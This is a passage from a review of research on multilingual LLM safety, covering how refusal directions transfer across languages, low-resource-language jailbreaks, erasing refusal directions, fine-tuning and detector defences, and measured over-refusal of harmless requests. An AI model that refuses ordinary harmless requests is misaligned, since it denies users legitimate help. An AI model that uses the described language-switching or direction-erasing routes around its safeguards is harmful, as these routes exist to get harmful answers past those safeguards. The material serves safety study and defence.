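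In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the English refusal direction in 13 other languages. Erasing it made models more compliant in all of them, and erasing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a similar direction in many languages. Yet with no intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba.

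Wang and colleagues argue that such gaps arise because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. They measure the separation between the two groups of activations by the silhouette score, which is higher when the groups are further apart and each is more compact. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, it separated the prompts less well in German than in Yoruba, yet it complied with only 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German.

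The universality claimed in the title also has limits. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language in the test. It adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and reports that transfer depends on how well safety training worked in the source language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal works the same way across languages in some model architectures but not in others.

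### Harm detected but not refused

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, the answer doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and still didn't refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these cases in three models and 23 languages. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was a refusal.

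On average the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. These are some of the refusal rates for harmful prompts, in percent:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 94.2 | 86.9 |
| Chinese | 81.3 | 92.1 | 82.0 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 89.7 | 57.0 |
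| Arabic | 82.5 | 93.5 | 79.7 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 66.6 | 20.8 |
| Average of 10 high-resource languages | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| Average of 7 medium-resource languages | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 |
| Average of 6 low-resource languages | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |

Llama's weakness in Japanese resembles the high Japanese attack success rate that Li and colleagues found in Vicuna, which is also based on a LLaMA model. All three models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese, so these results don't support grouping Russian with the vulnerable languages.

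To see whether the models registered the harm, Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction *v* in the same way as Arditi and colleagues, but from ten high-resource languages together. They used a middle layer, the one where erasing the direction reduced refusals most. A prompt's harmfulness score measures how far its activation at the last token, *h*(*x*), reaches along that direction:

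$$s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

Li et al. summarize the scores with AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones.

A model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still fail to refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it refuses whenever the score is above 6. If harmful English prompts score about 9 and harmless ones about 2, it refuses only the harmful ones. If harmful Swahili prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 1, the scores still separate them perfectly, but the model answers both. Aziz and colleagues tested this account by adding the direction artificially. Refusals of harmful prompts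 rose, and lower-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their peak refusal rate.

They then trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. When the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the direction, and otherwise they removed it. In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. The difference between the two rates, which they call selectivity, grew from 34.0 to 54.5 points. The method closed about half of the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages in refusal of harmful prompts, without changing the models' weights.

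For Llama, the intervention improved selectivity only when the classifier's data included the target-language examples. Selectivity was 26.6 points with no intervention, 19.0 when the classifier used only high-resource data, and 41.5 with the examples.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 93.7% of them were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. In Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the classifier labelled correctly but the model still didn't refuse. Amharic was the extreme case, where the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts. Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts even after the direction had been strengthened, so a low score can't fully explain those failures.

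### Where the later studies disagree

*Minionese* examines 18 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, an open-weight multilingual model. Like Li et al. (2024), it finds that the models often carry information about harm that doesn't lead to a refusal. In many languages where the models answered harmful prompts, a simple classifier could still identify those prompts from the activations, but the activations didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction.

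The two studies' results differ for some of the languages with the least text. In *Minionese*, the classifier's AUC approached chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu, so it could barely detect harmfulness there. Aziz and colleagues also tested Yoruba, in two of the same models, and detected harmfulness well above chance in every language.

Part of the difference may come from which layers were measured, since Aziz and colleagues used the middle of the network. The choice of harmless prompts probably matters more. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from a general collection of instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and wording. *Minionese* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless near-copy, so a classifier can't separate the two by topic or sentence structure. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence becomes a request for a letter encouraging peace.

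Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this explanation directly. They trained classifiers on English activations and applied them to nine other languages, once with ordinary harmless instructions and once with prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
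|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor translation may explain some of the drop, because a small error can erase the difference between two similar requests. But the drop was 0.208 for Telugu and 0.039 for Arabic, although their back-translations matched the English about equally well. At one point, Balani and Panda describe both groups of XSTest prompts as safe, which must be a mistake, since the comparison would otherwise make no sense. Their results weaken the claim that models recognize harm almost as well in low-resource languages, because the models keep only some of this ability in Swahili and very little in Amharic.

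Results for Swahili also depend on the model. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal remains when harmful prompts are in four African languages. For literal Swahili translations, the figure was 27% in Llama but slightly negative in Mistral and Qwen2.5, meaning that harmful prompts shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Gemma, which they didn't test, refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts in the study by Aziz and colleagues.

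The two main studies also differ on whether refusal works once the harm signal is strong enough. *Minionese* reports no case where a model represented harm adequately but still failed to refuse. Qwen's behavior in Amharic looks like such a case, although the added direction may have been too weak or a poor fit for Amharic. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers a reason to expect such failures. In Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, the refusal direction is almost at right angles to the harm direction. Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence on cause because they changed the activations and observed the effects, while *Minionese* acknowledges that its evidence is correlational.

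Neither study confirms Li and colleagues' claim about narrow and wide focus, because neither measured the importance of individual words. Both support the more general idea behind the plot, that a question's language changes how the model represents it and that this affects refusal. It is less clear that Li and colleagues' explanation applies to Vicuna. A weak signal can explain a failure to refuse only if the model refuses reliably when the signal is strong, and Vicuna gave unsafe answers to about half of the questions even in English.

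## Fine-tuning as a defence

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on some of their own questions paired with refusals, and the average success rate of attacks on it fell by 96.2%. The drop is large, but they didn't test whether the model still answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### How LoRA works

Retraining all 7 billion weights takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the update is

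$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank *r* is small, such as 8. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training changes *B*.

A typical attention matrix in a 7B Vicuna model is 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. Li and colleagues don't report the rank they used, but at rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Their product is the same size as *W* and can change every weight in it, but the change has rank at most 8. This limit may matter little for refusal, since Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

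### Training on 100 questions

The training set started with 100 English questions, 50 that had succeeded as attacks on Vicuna and 50 that had failed. Li and colleagues added the same questions in the other eight languages, which makes 900 examples. If Vicuna's original answer to a version was safe, they kept it as the target. If it was unsafe or invalid, they replaced it with a short refusal. They trained for ten epochs, meaning ten passes through the set, and then tested the model on their dataset again:

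| Language | ASR after fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, if out of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.071 | 20 |
| Japanese | 0.064 | 18 |
| Spanish | 0.036 | 10 |
| Arabic | 0.018 | 5 |
| English | 0.007 | 2 |
| French | 0.004 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 0.004 | 1 |
| Russian | 0.004 | 1 |
| Swahili | 0.000 | 0 |

The mean rate of unsafe answers over the nine languages fell from 0.608 to 0.023, a 96.2% reduction. Swahili went from the highest rate to zero. Chinese, which had been close to English, now has the highest rate, and Chinese and Japanese together account for about two thirds of the remaining unsafe answers. Li and colleagues don't discuss why.

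The last column assumes 280 questions because the published rates can't come from 365 questions. One unsafe answer out of 365 would round to 0.003 and two would round to 0.005, so a rate of 0.004 is impossible. If every language had the same number of questions, only 280 or 281 fits all nine rates. Li and colleagues don't mention leaving any questions out.

### Memorized answers can't explain the drop

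Li and colleagues took the 100 training questions from the dataset they used for the test, and they don't report setting any questions aside. Vicuna could therefore have memorized some of the refusals, but it must also have learned something that carried over to new questions. Even if every remaining successful attack used one of the 265 questions it had never seen, the mean ASR on those would be 0.023 × 365/265, or about 3.2%, far below the original 61%. If the test had only 280 questions and included all 100 from training, the figure would be 3.6%.

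Those new questions still came from the same sources and fell into the same eight categories. Li and colleagues don't report results for other kinds of harmful question, or for the fine-tuned model with jailbreak templates.

### What else the model may refuse

After fine-tuning, Vicuna still answered general questions accurately, but its answers were shorter. Li and colleagues don't say how much shorter, how many questions they asked or in which languages. The results are less clear than their introduction, where they say that fine-tuning did not compromise the model's performance. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeat this claim in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*.

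Li et al. also report no test of whether the fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests. Such over-refusal is likely, because the training set contained no ordinary requests and some of its "harmful" questions were probably harmless. Before fine-tuning, for example, Vicuna answered almost every campaigning question. The fine-tuned model's mean ASR over all categories is 2.3%, so it must now refuse nearly all of these questions, unless its answers have become invalid. Some of the 96.2% reduction in ASR is therefore probably over-refusal, which the study counts as improved safety.

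A further doubt is that a model could do well on the Swahili training data by learning to refuse anything in Swahili, because most of the targets were newly written refusals. Vicuna's Swahili answers had been unsafe for 92.1% of the questions, leaving only 29 with safe or invalid answers. Even if all 29 answers were safe and their questions were among the 100 used for training, the other 71 targets would have been newly written refusals. The real number was probably above 90, compared with about 50 in English.

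This is an inference, and an attack success rate of zero is equally consistent with a model that recognizes harm in Swahili very well. Testing the model on a few dozen ordinary Swahili questions would have shown which explanation was correct.

### Self-Defence and the mix of training data

Deng and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem with Self-Defence, a method in which the model writes most of its own training data. The model starts with a few English examples of unsafe requests with suitable answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. It then writes more of both kinds and translates them into the target languages, and the researchers fine-tune it on the result.

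"Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models" (Deng et al., 2024) tested fine-tuning on ChatGPT. The training data was 50 English pairs, 70% of them ordinary requests, and their translations into nine languages, for a total of 500 pairs. After three epochs, the average unsafe rate on MultiJail fell from 10.19% to 3.95% when the prompts were only translated, a relative cut of 61%. When the AIM jailbreak template was added, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%, a relative cut of only 26%. If Vicuna behaves similarly, the 96.2% reduction in attack success that Li et al. report is little evidence of how well their fine-tuned model would resist a template.

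Deng and colleagues then varied the share of safety examples. Safety here is the percentage of safe answers to a sample of MultiJail questions. Usefulness is the average accuracy on two multilingual benchmarks, XNLI and X-CSQA, with 180 questions from each:

| Share of safety examples | Safe, plain translation | Safe, with template | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33 | 37.00 | 46.67 |
| 30% | 93.00 | 34.00 | 41.39 |
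| 70% | 95.33 | 69.00 | 40.83 |
| 100% | 97.67 | 83.67 | 35.28 |

Li and colleagues' training set corresponds to the last row, which has the safest answers and the lowest usefulness. Most of the loss in usefulness came from XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy there fell from 40% to 23.33%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that had only become worse at the task should score near 33%, so this one was probably refusing some questions or not answering in the expected form. Deng and colleagues suspect that their refusals were too brief, and suggest training on fuller explanations of why a request is unsafe.

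The first row is odd because fine-tuning ChatGPT on ordinary requests alone raised the share of safe answers with the template from 17.6% to 37%, averaged over the nine non-English languages. Adding 30% safety examples didn't raise it further. The sample was small, but this suggests that much of the improvement against the template came from fine-tuning itself, not from the refusals in the safety examples.

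### Is English enough?

Safety data is easiest to get in English, so it would be useful if training in English protected every language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests whether it does, using two Llama models that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests. The paper uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

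In the 70B model, English-only training left an average ASR of 9.06% in six lower-resource European languages, compared with 0.77% after training in all 12 languages of the dataset. The multilingual set was also 12 times as large, so some of that difference may come from the amount of data.

In the 8B model, English-only training gave the lower attack success rate (3.29% against 5.98%), but that model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed in either model, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

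### Copying the safety of English

Some newer methods use a model's behavior in English as the standard for its other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the reward gap, which measures how much more likely a model finds a safe answer than an unsafe one. For a question *x*, a safe answer *y*<sub>*s*</sub> and an unsafe answer *y*<sub>*u*</sub>, it is

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

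where π is the probability the model gives an answer and |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, so in Swahili the model hardly preferred the safe answer at all. MPO trains the gap in each other language to match the English gap for the same question. A second term in the loss keeps the model's English activations close to what they were.

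With 100 questions in seven languages, or 700 pairs, Llama's mean ASR on MultiJail fell from 31.91% to 5.98%. In Swahili it fell from 37.78% to 10.79%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left Swahili at 39.37%, whereas Li and colleagues got zero with ordinary fine-tuning. Their short refusals may have been easier to learn, and they tested on questions from the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues also count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so a model can't improve its score by writing nonsense.

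Fine-tuning caused little measured loss in Llama's performance. Its average score on a knowledge test in six other languages fell from 45.35 to 44.67, while its math score in those languages rose from 40.13 to 44.67. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, need even less data: translated prompts, but no translated answers. Their method adds a term to the loss that pushes a model to represent a prompt in the same way in every language. It takes the activation at the last token of each version, passes it through a small trained layer and scales it to length 1. The resulting vectors become the columns of a matrix, whose singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>, … show how far the vectors spread over different directions. With ten languages, if all the vectors point the same way, the largest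 value is √10 and the rest are 0. If they are all at right angles, every value is 1. The added loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant. The loss is smallest when the first singular value dominates. This is a way of training into the model what Aziz and colleagues did from outside with their classifier, which strengthened a weak harm signal as the model ran.

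Bu and colleagues report the share of safe answers, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Mean of 10 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.33 | 6.11 | 12.22 | 59.55 |
| DPO | 99.44 | 7.22 | 17.22 | 66.44 |
| MPO | 81.11 | 4.44 | 42.78 | 65.50 |
| DPO with the consistency loss | 99.44 | 92.78 | 97.22 | 95.94 |

MPO did much worse here than in its developers' tests, and on Gemma-2-9B it lowered the mean from 81.78% to 78.95%. The languages and test questions differed, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but the result still makes MPO look less dependable. The consistency loss also had an advantage, because the test questions came from the same collection as the training data. Bu and colleagues report limited impact on general ability. As with the Vicuna experiment, though, a high share of safe answers to harmful questions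 doesn't show whether the model also refuses harmless ones.

### Measuring over-refusal

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a dataset to test both. They replaced the harmful phrases in English prompts with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. Each harmful prompt therefore has harmless counterparts with nearly the same wording. They also kept every version of a test prompt out of the training data.

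They trained several open-weight models on refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful answers for the harmless ones, and then applied DPO. These are results for three of the models, in percent, with a math benchmark (GSM8K) as a check on general ability:

| Model | Stage | ASR | Over-refusal | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 63.3 |
| | fine-tuned | 3.0 | 13.4 | 50.3 |
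| | with DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 83.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 4.3 | 28.4 | 75.6 |
| | with DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 84.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 1.7 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| | with DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 68.5 |

The fine-tuning stage, which is the closest to what Li and colleagues did, raised over-refusal in all three models even though the training data included harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. Li and colleagues trained Vicuna without such examples, so its over-refusal probably rose by more. DPO undid most of the increase in Llama and brought Apertus below its original level, but Olmo still refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. None of the three models recovered its math score.

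The over-refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Even so, a model with a low ASR can still refuse many harmless prompts. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B had the same ASR and refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts, so both rates can be low in the same model, at least on this test.

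### Detectors outside the model

Lemofouet and colleagues note in their review that later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, even when the new data is harmless. A separate detector that checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot avoids this problem and leaves the chatbot's abilities unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues built a jailbreak detector called MLJailDe from DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. They translated English jailbreaks and harmless prompts into ten low-resource languages, and kept a translated jailbreak only if it still worked. This left 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts. Training pulls the detector's representations of jailbreaks together across languages and pushes them away from those of harmless prompts. It also gives the jailbreaks more weight because there are fewer of them.

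The MLJailDe detector reached an F1 score of 98.5%, and 97.1% on languages it hadn't seen in training. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags. The 660 test prompts were 60 prompts in 11 languages, half of them harmless. Thirty harmless prompts are too few to show how often the detector would wrongly block ordinary users. Its training examples were prompts written to get around safeguards, so it might miss a harmful question asked directly in Swahili.
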